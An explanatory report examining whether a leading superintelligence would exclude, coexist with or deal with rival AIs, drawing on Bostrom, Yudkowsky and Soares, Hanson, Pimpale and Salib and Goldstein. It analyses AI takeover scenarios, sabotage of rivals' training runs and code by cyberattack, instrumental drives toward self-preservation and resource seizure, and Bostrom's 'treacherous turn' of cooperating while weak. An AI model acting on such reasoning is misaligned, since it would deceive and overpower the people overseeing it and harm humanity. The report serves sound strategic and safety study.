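# Would the first superintelligence with a large lead shut out its rivals?

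## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) names Meta, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. These developers may build more than one superintelligence, and the systems may have different goals. Writers on AI have disagreed for years about what would happen then, especially about what the first superintelligence would do to the others.

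Suppose one AI is five months ahead of every other system and runs on most of the world's computing power. It learns that a developer in another country is training a second AI with different goals. This report calls the first AI the leader and the second the laggard. The laggard poses no danger today, but in half a year it might outbid the leader for electricity, steal its methods or attack it.

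One answer is exclusion, in which the leader stops the laggard from arising, growing or surviving, perhaps by sabotaging its training run or buying up the chips. Another is coexistence, in which the leader tolerates the laggard, willingly or because it has no better option, and the two exist side by side as rival states do. The remaining answer is a deal, in which the two AIs agree on some mix of their goals and act as one from then on.

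All three appear in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They find it plausible that a single AI reaches superintelligence first and dominates, but they also allow that several AIs might build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. They describe whether one AI will dominate as "a hard call".

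The answer matters a great deal to people. Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that if one AI cripples its rivals, the whole future depends on that AI's goals. If those goals match some reasonable notion of humanity's interest, the future probably goes well. Otherwise, "at best we will get paperclipped", meaning that the AI turns the world into something worthless to humans. With several AIs, no single set of goals decides everything. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help humans much, since two AIs can respect each other's property while ignoring everyone else's. They point out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting eggs from his hen.

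### Why different goals lead to conflict

The two AIs in the example need not wish each other harm. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their aims look compatible, because everything could be a red cube. But painting and cutting both take energy. If there is only enough energy to paint the whole world or to cut it all into cubes, any energy one person uses is unavailable to the other. Two AIs with compatible aims can conflict in the same way over matter, land or computing power.

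Grace says the example works for utility maximisers, meaning agents that always do what they believe will best serve a fixed measure of how good things are, but only if more resources would always serve that measure better. This condition fails for an AI that wants only one red room, which needs no more resources once it has enough paint, and for an AI that cares only about next Tuesday.

Grace also doubts that real AI systems will come very close to being maximisers. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it, some by much more than others. Customers may prefer the systems that maximise less because they cause fewer unpleasant surprises. An AI tasked with making Walmart profitable could plan and forecast like a good manager without ever planning to take over the world's energy supply.

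Most of the problem goes away if both AIs have modest aims, but not if only one does. A leader with modest aims still has a reason to stop a laggard that would eventually take everything, including the little the leader needs.

Competing for energy also doesn't have to mean fighting over it. Steelworks and data centres bid for the same electricity without sabotaging each other's supply. Scarcity gives the leader a reason to prefer a world without the laggard. Whether it acts on that preference depends on what it would lose by excluding the laggard and what it would gain from a settlement.

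### One AI or many copies

Software is easy to copy, so it is not obvious what "one AI" means. Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of machinery as a single AI so long as its parts do not become serious rivals as it expands. By this definition, ten thousand copies in forty data centres are one AI if they all work towards the same end, while two systems with different ends are two AIs even if the same company trained them in the same building. The two writers admit that this is mostly a choice of words, since AIs lack the clear boundaries between individuals that evolved organisms have.

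Two systems can run identical code and still be rivals. If two copies each have the goal "this machine should own as much as possible", they are rivals from the start, because "this machine" refers to a different machine for each copy. Conversely, two systems from competing developers whose only goal is more red things in the world are not rivals, provided each can tell that the other really has that goal.

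The same test applies when people stay in charge. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Its supporters mostly mean states and companies, and they assume that the operators can keep the AI under control. If so, the operators' goals are the ones that matter, and two obedient AIs that serve hostile governments still count as two.

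### Leads, advantages and singletons

A lead can be in time, capability or resources, and a large lead in one may not be a large lead in another. If, for illustration, both AIs double in capability once a year, a leader five months ahead is about a third more capable than the laggard. If both double every month, the same five months make it 32 times as capable. The leader in the example has most of the world's computing power, but a laggard with better ideas might still overtake it with less.

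The doubling time matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Amadori and colleagues place the threshold at the point where AI systems can do most or all of the work of advancing AI, so that human experts no longer limit the pace of progress. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect any gap to widen from then on. That is a disputed claim about how research works, not part of the definition.

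A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the exact phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. The early Cold War is a rough precedent. As Pimpale recounts, only the United States then had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower objected to the death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The idea never got past a strategy exercise, so nobody found out whether the American advantage was decisive.

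Pimpale prefers to include willingness to act in the definition. On this view, a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage, and the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and useless to another. Pimpale's example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept and a democracy would not. This definition is sensible for listing threats, but here it would make the answer to "would an AI with a decisive advantage use it?" yes by definition. Bostrom's narrower sense leaves that question open, so it is better for comparing exclusion with its alternatives.

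In a unipolar outcome one superintelligence shapes the future, and in a multipolar outcome several do. "Unipolar" does not mean the same as Bostrom's older word "singleton", though people often treat them as synonyms. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

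A singleton does not have to be an AI, or even a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it. A singleton can contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

All three answers can therefore end in a singleton. A leader that excludes everyone else becomes a singleton. Two AIs that make a deal and act as one can form a singleton together, and coexisting AIs would amount to one if they bound themselves to rules strong enough to put down any challenge. So an argument that the world will eventually have a singleton doesn't by itself support the claim that the first AI will shut out its rivals.

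### Where the question came from

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good supposed a machine that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. But he also said it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition that Gizmodo includes in its account of the passage. This concern is about the relationship between a machine and its makers, and doesn't involve a second machine with other plans.

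Forty years later, Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to prevent rivals from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton by some route, and he cited the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states. This is weak evidence, since a trend towards larger units can stop at several large ones. Bostrom also wrote that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for space, but that a bad one would bring down all of civilisation, with no healthier society left to overtake it.

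In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether anyone could get that far ahead. Those posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson asked whether anyone would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

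Hanson thought that something similar had already been tried. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a skilled team that built computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

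Hanson then listed what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Gaps grow when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy inputs from one another. The earliest life on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

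Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added recursivity, which is how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this, together with advantages that build on themselves, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse does little to improve the brain that designs the next mouse, but an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system that will make the next changes. If he was right, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI. Hanson answered that being able to rewrite oneself does not mean knowing how to do it usefully.

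Yudkowsky also briefly mentioned deals in this exchange. He said that one factor other people stressed was "compacts", the idea that competitors will end up less unequal if they can make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) framed the question mostly as it is still framed today. It asked whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and, separately, whether the project would use it. As Pimpale notes, people in the early 2010s could picture a program going from human level to strongly superintelligent within hours or weeks, but large language models need lengthy training. This suggests that the transition would take months or years, so several projects could advance at the same time.

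Critics draw a stronger conclusion. They say one project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, so AI should arrive more like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread across many projects through trade and theft, and with coalitions to offset the frontrunner's edge. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases this argument, then disputes it on the grounds that even gradual growth could leave one project far enough ahead to dominate.

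## The case that the first AI with a large lead would exclude its rivals

An AI far enough ahead to dominate the others would still need a reason to do it. Most of the reasons that people give come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where they are spread over several chapters. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no opponent.
2. A rival left alone may catch up and become a threat.
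3. A leader with a large enough lead can stop its rivals cheaply.
4. So the leader stops them while it can.

The conclusion follows only if nothing holds the leader back and it has no better option, such as a deal.

### Why a leader would want its rivals gone

Bostrom starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so a very wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring better technology and more resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi still needs computers, and it has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or take the computers away, including a rival superintelligence, which could do both.

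An AI that wants only one red room, as in Grace's example, may be an exception to this reasoning, but Bostrom argues that an AI whose goal is confined to one small place could still use a great deal of resources. An AI that cared only about its home planet could turn matter from elsewhere into computers that plan better, or into thicker defences around the planet. Once it could build space probes that copy themselves, collecting that matter would take only a single launch, so even a tiny benefit would justify the effort. This argument applies to an AI that wants to be as sure as possible of its red room, but not to one that is content to be fairly sure.

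A more important gap here is that Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is about a singleton, which no longer has serious rivals. For an AI that can't rule out other powerful AIs, he says the reasoning runs into strategic considerations "that we do not currently fully understand". A leader deciding what to do about a laggard is in that position. Instrumental convergence implies that the leader would want to be rid of the laggard, but it doesn't establish how much risk the leader would take to achieve that.

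Fear of rivals may give the leading AI a stronger motive to exclude them than desire for more resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have just built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a real problem for the first even if people alone would not be. A rival that is already training its own AI poses the same danger more directly.

Bostrom adds that a project that is level with its rival today could still fall behind later. Suppose two projects reach superintelligence a few days apart and neither can dominate the other. Research might then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so after a second big breakthrough, one project could finish a decisive technology in hours while the other was still days behind. Bostrom concedes that this effect disappears if spying and copying speed up just as much. But a leader that tolerates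 a rival has to worry about every future breakthrough as well as the current one.

The two motives can lead to different choices. Suppose the leader holds 60% of all resources, and attacking would give it a 70% chance of having everything and a 30% chance of ending with nothing. An AI that values every extra unit equally would attack, because its expected share would rise from 60% to 70%. An AI that needs only a tenth of the world's resources would not, because it already has all it wants and would face a 30% chance of losing it.

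Now suppose that the laggard, if left alone, has a 40% chance of eventually taking everything. The modest AI then has a 60% chance of keeping what it needs if it waits and a 70% chance if it attacks, so it also attacks. Modest goals therefore make a leader peaceful only if it expects the laggard to stay weak or to leave it alone.

### What exclusion requires

Pimpale replaces the vague standard of world domination with one that is easier to check. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop its own, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Pimpale reasons that an actor who can keep this up will eventually dominate the world, whatever the initial balance of power.

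By this test, a leader can exclude a laggard while letting it exist, trade and even improve, provided the laggard stays below a ceiling that the leader sets. Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that creates a "CERN for AI", a joint research project modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, with strong punishments for countries that defect. The countries that lead the project would collectively gain a decisive advantage without fighting.

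Sebastian Hagen described an even lighter form in Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Hagen imagined an AI that lets human development continue normally and steps in only to block catastrophes. It would deal with a dangerous rival by interfering with the rival's hardware, which Hagen thought closer to police action than to war. With a large enough hardware lead, it could let the rival run and contain it afterwards.

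The leading AI could exclude its rivals by sabotaging their projects, using military force, getting governments to ban or restrict them, or buying up the inputs they need. A ban needs the cooperation of governments, perhaps including the one hosting the rival. Buying up chips or electricity needs willing sellers and a legal system that permits the result, and Bostrom notes that a frontrunner is especially exposed to taxation, expropriation and antitrust action. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's.

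Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, still works when everyone knows about it, so its owner can often get what it wants by threatening to use it. A covert capability is useless once the other side finds out about it, so its owner can benefit only by using it. Pimpale therefore expects covert capabilities to do more harm, and thinks that usually only nation states can hold public ones. An AI without a state behind it would then have few ways to exclude rivals by threat alone.

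### Whether a leader could do it cheaply

*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* explains why Yudkowsky and Soares put only one superintelligence, Sable, in their book's story. They consider the outcome hard to predict, but their best guess is that a threshold probably lies between present AIs and AIs that can develop their own technologies, and that one AI will cross it first, which could put it far ahead of the rest. They compare this threshold to the one in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average and explodes if each produces 1.02. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a hundred rounds leave about 130 in the first case and about 7,200 in the second. They also allow that there may be no threshold, and that competing companies may improve their AIs in lockstep.

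Their example from the AI industry is less convincing than the physics. They say that ChatGPT was basically alone in its class when OpenAI released it, but also that other companies caught up later, so crossing an important threshold first didn't keep OpenAI's competitors from following. An AI that could invent its own technologies might use its lead better than OpenAI did, but the lead would need to last long enough.

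Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that a large lead usually would not be enough to shut out rivals, because a breakthrough takes time to become power. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. Wu argues that competitors can use this time to work from the same science, and that resisting the leader is easier than controlling every competitor. The leader also may not know about projects that develop in secret.

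The claim about secret projects is the weakest part of this argument if frontier AI continues to need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. The claim that resisting is easier than controlling is more plausible for old technologies than for new ones. A small country can't resist a nuclear power by force if it has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. A superintelligence might need much less than seven years to turn a discovery into a weapon.

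Pimpale describes frontier AI development as quite vulnerable to physical and cyber attack at present. But the leader's own data centres are vulnerable too, so a campaign of sabotage could harm the leader as much as the laggard.

Shutting out a rival is much riskier if a nuclear-armed state backs it. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that mutual deterrence depends on three conditions: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order a second strike, their weapons must survive the first one, and the damage must matter to the attacker. Superior technology could remove any of these conditions. Pimpale warns that a large AI lead could let a state disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades.

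Bostrom describes how an AI might stop caring about retaliation. Digital minds can keep backups, so a counterattack that killed nine-tenths of them would hardly deter them if they could restore the dead at once. Minds with unlimited lifespans might also accept losing infrastructure that they can rebuild.

Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview, reports that two guests hold the opposite view. They argue that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the actual target, so even with AI it would be very hard to be nearly certain of success. They think a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the stakes unchanged, presumably because the remaining 5% could still destroy cities. A superintelligence with backups in many safe places might accept that risk, but one that still depended on a few dozen large data centres, and on the people and power stations that keep them running,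 probably could not. The first superintelligence would have that dependence for at least a while, so "cheaply" seems to describe what a mature superintelligence could do better than what a new one could.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The usual historical test case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom calls it only "vaguely analogous", but it has the main features of the scenario: one leader, one obvious laggard, and a lead that both sides expected to end. Pimpale notes that Soviet spies were already sending back data from the American programme.

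Bostrom describes two ways in which the United States could have tried to make its position permanent. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened, or if necessary carried out, a first strike on the industry behind any new nuclear programme. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both advocated this approach. Alternatively, it could have used the bomb to bargain for a strong world government, a United Nations with no vetoes and its own nuclear monopoly.

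The United States tried a version of the second in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none of them could have blocked its own punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and refused. The United States did not go to war over the refusal, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949.

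The Soviet Union, left alone, caught up and became a mortal threat to the United States, as the argument for exclusion predicts. But the United States let this happen. One explanation is that the American advantage was never decisive. Wu takes this view, and so did an anonymous member of Grace's reading group, who pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This commenter thought that losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. Another member, Joshua Fox, thought the United States could have won by attacking with its first few bombs and replacing them quickly. These opinions aren't historical research, and the anonymous commenter admitted that nobody can check an alternate history. But if the advantage wasn't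 decisive, this case doesn't show what a leader would do with a decisive one.

The other explanation is that the United States could have won but chose not to. If so, the monopoly is a real counterexample, at least for human governments, and we would need to explain why the United States held back.

The United States tried secrecy first. Even while it was fighting Germany alongside the Soviet Union, it hid the bomb project from the Soviets and shared it with Britain and Canada. Then it tried a treaty. It stopped short of war, which would have brought by far the greatest losses. This sequence looks like a leader that excludes its rival as far as it can without great losses, and it fits Bostrom's opinion that conquest by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably" costly even during the monopoly. It fits a government with moral scruples equally well, because war was also the most immoral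 option. The episode therefore can't show whether the likely losses or moral scruples kept the United States from war.

### Would an AI hold back as a government might?

Bostrom lists several things that might keep a human organisation from using a decisive advantage and argues that each might fail to restrain an AI.

People and states avoid large gambles. Few people would bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. These gambles break even on average, so an AI that valued every extra unit equally would be indifferent to them and would accept them at slightly better odds. A member of Grace's reading group, writing as Larks, applied this to the monopoly, arguing that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance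 of destruction, but that an AI that wanted the resources of the whole reachable universe might accept it.

Uncertainty also discourages people from trying anything drastic and irreversible, because even revolutions that succeed in taking power often fail to bring about what their leaders promised. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be less uncertain about its situation. *dont bet the future*, an essay on AI and geopolitics, argues instead that uncertainty about AI development and its military uses is inherent and lasting, which makes any bid for dominance risky and favours cooperation.

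Both may be right, because a superintelligence could understand human politics far better than any general does and still be unsure what another AI has hidden. Bostrom himself expects that digital minds could design weapons without leaving much of a physical trace. Hidden weapons make it riskier to attack the laggard but also riskier to leave it alone, so they don't clearly favour peace.

Internal dissent also restrains human groups from seizing power. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and disenfranchise the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do it to the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules, in case they end up in a losing group. This restraint doesn't apply to a single unified AI, because it has no members who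 could turn on each other.

It is less certain that the leader would be unified. It would have to run many copies of itself and build successors, and it would stay unified only if they all shared its final goal. Bostrom says that groups of digital minds fully committed to a common goal would avoid much of the friction in human organisations, but that creating them requires a partial solution to the problem of controlling an AI's goals. A leader without such a solution would have to guard against its own copies as well as the laggard. If people were still in charge of the leader, their quarrels would matter as much as they do in any government.

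Human decision makers also have moral scruples, and sometimes refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits. Sometimes they act out a role, such as that of a loyal officer, instead of pursuing an objective. Bostrom says that this need not be true of an AI. But an AI that learned largely from human writing could well pick up human inhibitions.

Even a more moral AI might exclude its rivals. Pimpale recounts that Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an AI with good goals to halt all competing and potentially unsafe projects. An AI that cared a great deal about people could decide that it was immoral to let a dangerous rival grow. Good values would probably have more effect on which rivals it excluded, and how, than on whether it excluded any.

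Finally, an AI might be able to stop its rivals with much less risk and harm. Bostrom imagines a state that could disarm every other state at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. Such a state would find a first strike far more tempting than the United States did in 1947. With a still larger lead, it might persuade other populations to give up their weapons. He doubts there would be any cogent moral objection to this if the purpose was to replace arms races with a fair world government.

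Most of these replies show only that an AI could lack a human restraint, not that it would. Bostrom concludes, fairly cautiously, that an AI with a large enough advantage is more likely than a human organisation to use it to form a singleton. Wu makes the plainest objection, that an AI may not want power over the world. If an AI has many different objectives, the decision that scores best overall may not be the one that helps it take control. This is possible, but even an AI with no wish to rule anyone can, out of fear, prefer that nobody else be in a position to rule it.

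Early peaceful behaviour would also be weak evidence of a leading AI's long-term intentions. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because others could still stop it, and strikes once it is strong enough. The same reasoning applies between AIs, so a leader that has coexisted with a weaker rival for months may be tolerant, or it may not be ready to strike yet.

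### Motive and ability

Two of the argument's claims are about the leader's motive: that almost any goal is easier to achieve without opponents, and that nothing in the leader's character or organisation would hold it back. A third claim, that the leader could stop its rivals with little effort, is about ability. The fourth, that the laggard might catch up, is about both, because the laggard's ability to catch up gives the leader a motive to stop it.

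Someone could reject the conclusion either because they expect AIs to be too modest or scrupulous to exclude rivals, or because they expect small leads and fast diffusion to leave the leader unable to do so. Either reason would be enough, but questions of motive and ability can't be settled entirely separately, because the leader needs less motive when exclusion is easier and safer. A slight preference for having no rivals would be enough if exclusion took almost no effort or risk, but the leader would have to be very greedy or very frightened to risk a nuclear war.

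## The case that rival AIs would coexist

Most people who expect rival AIs to coexist doubt that the leader could get rid of its rivals in time, or think it would lose more than it gained by trying. They rarely claim that the leader would be kind.

The resulting multipolar world could take two different forms. A handful of powerful AIs might keep one another in check, like the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe, or AIs might copy themselves until the energy supply can support no more. Game theory best describes a world with only five AIs, because anything one of them does changes what the other four should do. In a world with a billion, each AI is more like a wheat farmer, who has to take the market price and the law as they are, so the economics of large markets and the theory of evolution are more useful.

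### What the leader would need

To dominate, the leader must be several rounds of self-improvement ahead and must turn its extra capability into power before a rival reaches the same level. If training a successor takes three to six months, as it often has for recent frontier models, a five-month lead may amount to only one round.

Most ways of shutting out a rival look too slow for a close race. Winning political influence and using it to ban competitors takes years. The leader would have to earn enormous sums to buy up the chips, while competitors sell nearly equal AIs. A cyberattack could be quick enough, though. A leader that broke into the laggard's computers could delete the new model or, less obviously, plant small errors in its training code. Coexistence may therefore depend on whether the laggard can keep a superintelligence out of its computers, and nobody knows whether it could.

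Wu finds a weakness in each of the usual arguments for a single dominant AI. Perfectly loyal subsystems might keep all the leader's secrets, for example, but a competitor that does its own research doesn't need to steal them. There may also be no level of capability at which an AI automatically wins, because the outcome depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. And if a few simple principles are enough to build a self-improving AI, many small teams could build one.

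Wu also expects physical limits to slow the leader down. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, about 8,000 times as much as a human player. This is a weak reason to expect coexistence, since the leader's rivals need electricity too.

Doubts about each step add up. If the case for a single dominant AI needs four independent steps, the conclusion is only 41% likely when each step is 80% likely, but 81% likely when each is 95% likely. Wu puts no numbers on the steps and concludes only that competition between several AIs is a possibility we can't neglect, which is a much weaker claim than that AIs would coexist.

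Even a stable balance on Earth might not last. Once AIs can launch space probes that copy themselves, whoever settles a distant region first may be very hard to dislodge. An AI that could stop the others from launching would end up with almost everything beyond Earth, even if it never attacked them at home. It might have to keep blocking them for thousands or even millions of years, so it would need lasting superiority, not just a few months' lead.

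### Law and property

Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate, has long argued that AIs would live under law. His forecast in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) is "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and courts and customers punish the ones that misbehave. He expects the best AIs in each area to have many similarly able competitors. If he is right, no AI would have a large lead, so his forecast assumes that the situation in which exclusion is most likely won't arise.

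Hanson made an older, more general argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asks readers to imagine that they have to move to another country. They would look for one where they could earn a living and buy things cheaply without much fear of theft. They wouldn't spend long on what its citizens tell pollsters about their values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots the same way. Once robots are far more capable than people, people would be like retirees, with few skills to sell but property to live on. They would be safe if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves.

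Hanson argues in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that powerful robots would keep to such a law for the same reasons that younger people don't rob all the retirees today, though they could. The young would have to organise the robbery, and the retirees would hear about it and fight back or suggest another victim. Afterwards everyone would have to worry about being next. Hanson expects the same obstacles to protect people from robots only if the robots become powerful gradually and peacefully, while living and trading among people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that he isn't claiming "we have nothing to fear from robots".

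Affection also protects the retirees, since most people like their grandparents. *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI* tries to separate the part of Hanson's argument that depends on affection from the part that doesn't. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to break the promise safely has to recruit a majority in secret, and every recruit has a reason to inform on the plot, because the others may punish those who kept quiet. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, so most of the robbers would have to fear being the next victims. Selfish AIs could reason this way as well as people can.

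The same essay points out that this stops working when one agent is stronger than all the others combined, because that agent has no need to recruit anyone. Three agents that are together as strong as everyone else would also find it much easier to conspire than millions would. Law therefore protects a weak AI better in a world of a billion AIs than in a world of five. It might not protect a weaker AI at all from a leader that already runs on most of the world's computing power, unless the armies, power stations and chip factories outside the leader's control matter more than that computing power.

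A clear line between victims and everyone else is also dangerous, because the robbers can then trust one another to stop after one robbery. The line between humans and AIs is very clear, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that property rights among AIs would help people. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* notes that the laws that kept the peace among European nations did little for Native Americans.

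The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, hopes to make such a balance more likely by design. Its book *Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson (updated by Duettmann in 2024), proposes extending the institutions through which people already cooperate to include AIs. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, takes as its model the United States Constitution, which gives each official as little power as the job allows and sets institutions with conflicting aims against one another. Each AI would be a small player that gets most of what it wants by paying others for it, so it would have an interest in defending the rules.

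The chapter also argues for avoiding even the appearance that one AI might win, because a government that believes its rival will soon control the world has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. But the chapter concedes that the habit of voluntary dealing could break down if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. The checks would therefore have to be in place before anyone gained a large lead.

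The blogger Bayesian Investor, responding to the book, objects that the Constitution works only because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. AIs will probably have much better tools for cooperating, such as directly exchanging parts of their internal representations, and may use them more with one another than with people. AIs could then follow every rule of voluntary cooperation while people faced something like an unchecked government.

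### Gains from trade

Even an AI that could break the law and get away with it might do better by trading with its rivals. Suppose one AI is best at designing chips and another at designing drugs. Each can buy from the other what it would make badly itself. If the chip designer destroys the drug designer, it gets whatever it can capture but loses the drug designs it would have bought later.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, work out a version of this argument in detail, although their two players are humanity and an AI. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of value:

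| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. It therefore attacks in either case. Humans reason the same way, so each side ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked.

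A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because no court would be left to punish the winner for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then make small deals that courts can enforce, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. This gives both sides a selfish reason to keep the peace, provided the series of deals has no fixed end. If it had one, each side would plan to attack shortly before it, and the other would try to attack even sooner.

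The calculation treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein admit this, and say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But that is true only if the traders are very patient. If each deal is worth at least 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series never adds up to more than 5,000. At one deal a day this is a discount of about 20% a year, which is steep, but at one deal a month it is only about 0.7% a year. A small constant risk that the other side will attack has the same effect as impatience. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but the calculation still implies that peace is the better choice only if the gains from trade are large or the traders are patient.

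Large gains from trade don't guarantee peace either. Salib and Goldstein note that their repeated game has two stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to trade, both trade, and if each expects an attack, both attack. A leader and a laggard that know little about each other could easily end up attacking each other.

Human history offers moderate support for the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace, and a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. But major trading partners fought each other in the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein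 list among the wars that arguably began because one power feared another's rise.

### When the leader can make everything itself

A superintelligence could benefit from buying things from a weaker AI even if it could make them better itself. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. Making something yourself can keep you from more valuable work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

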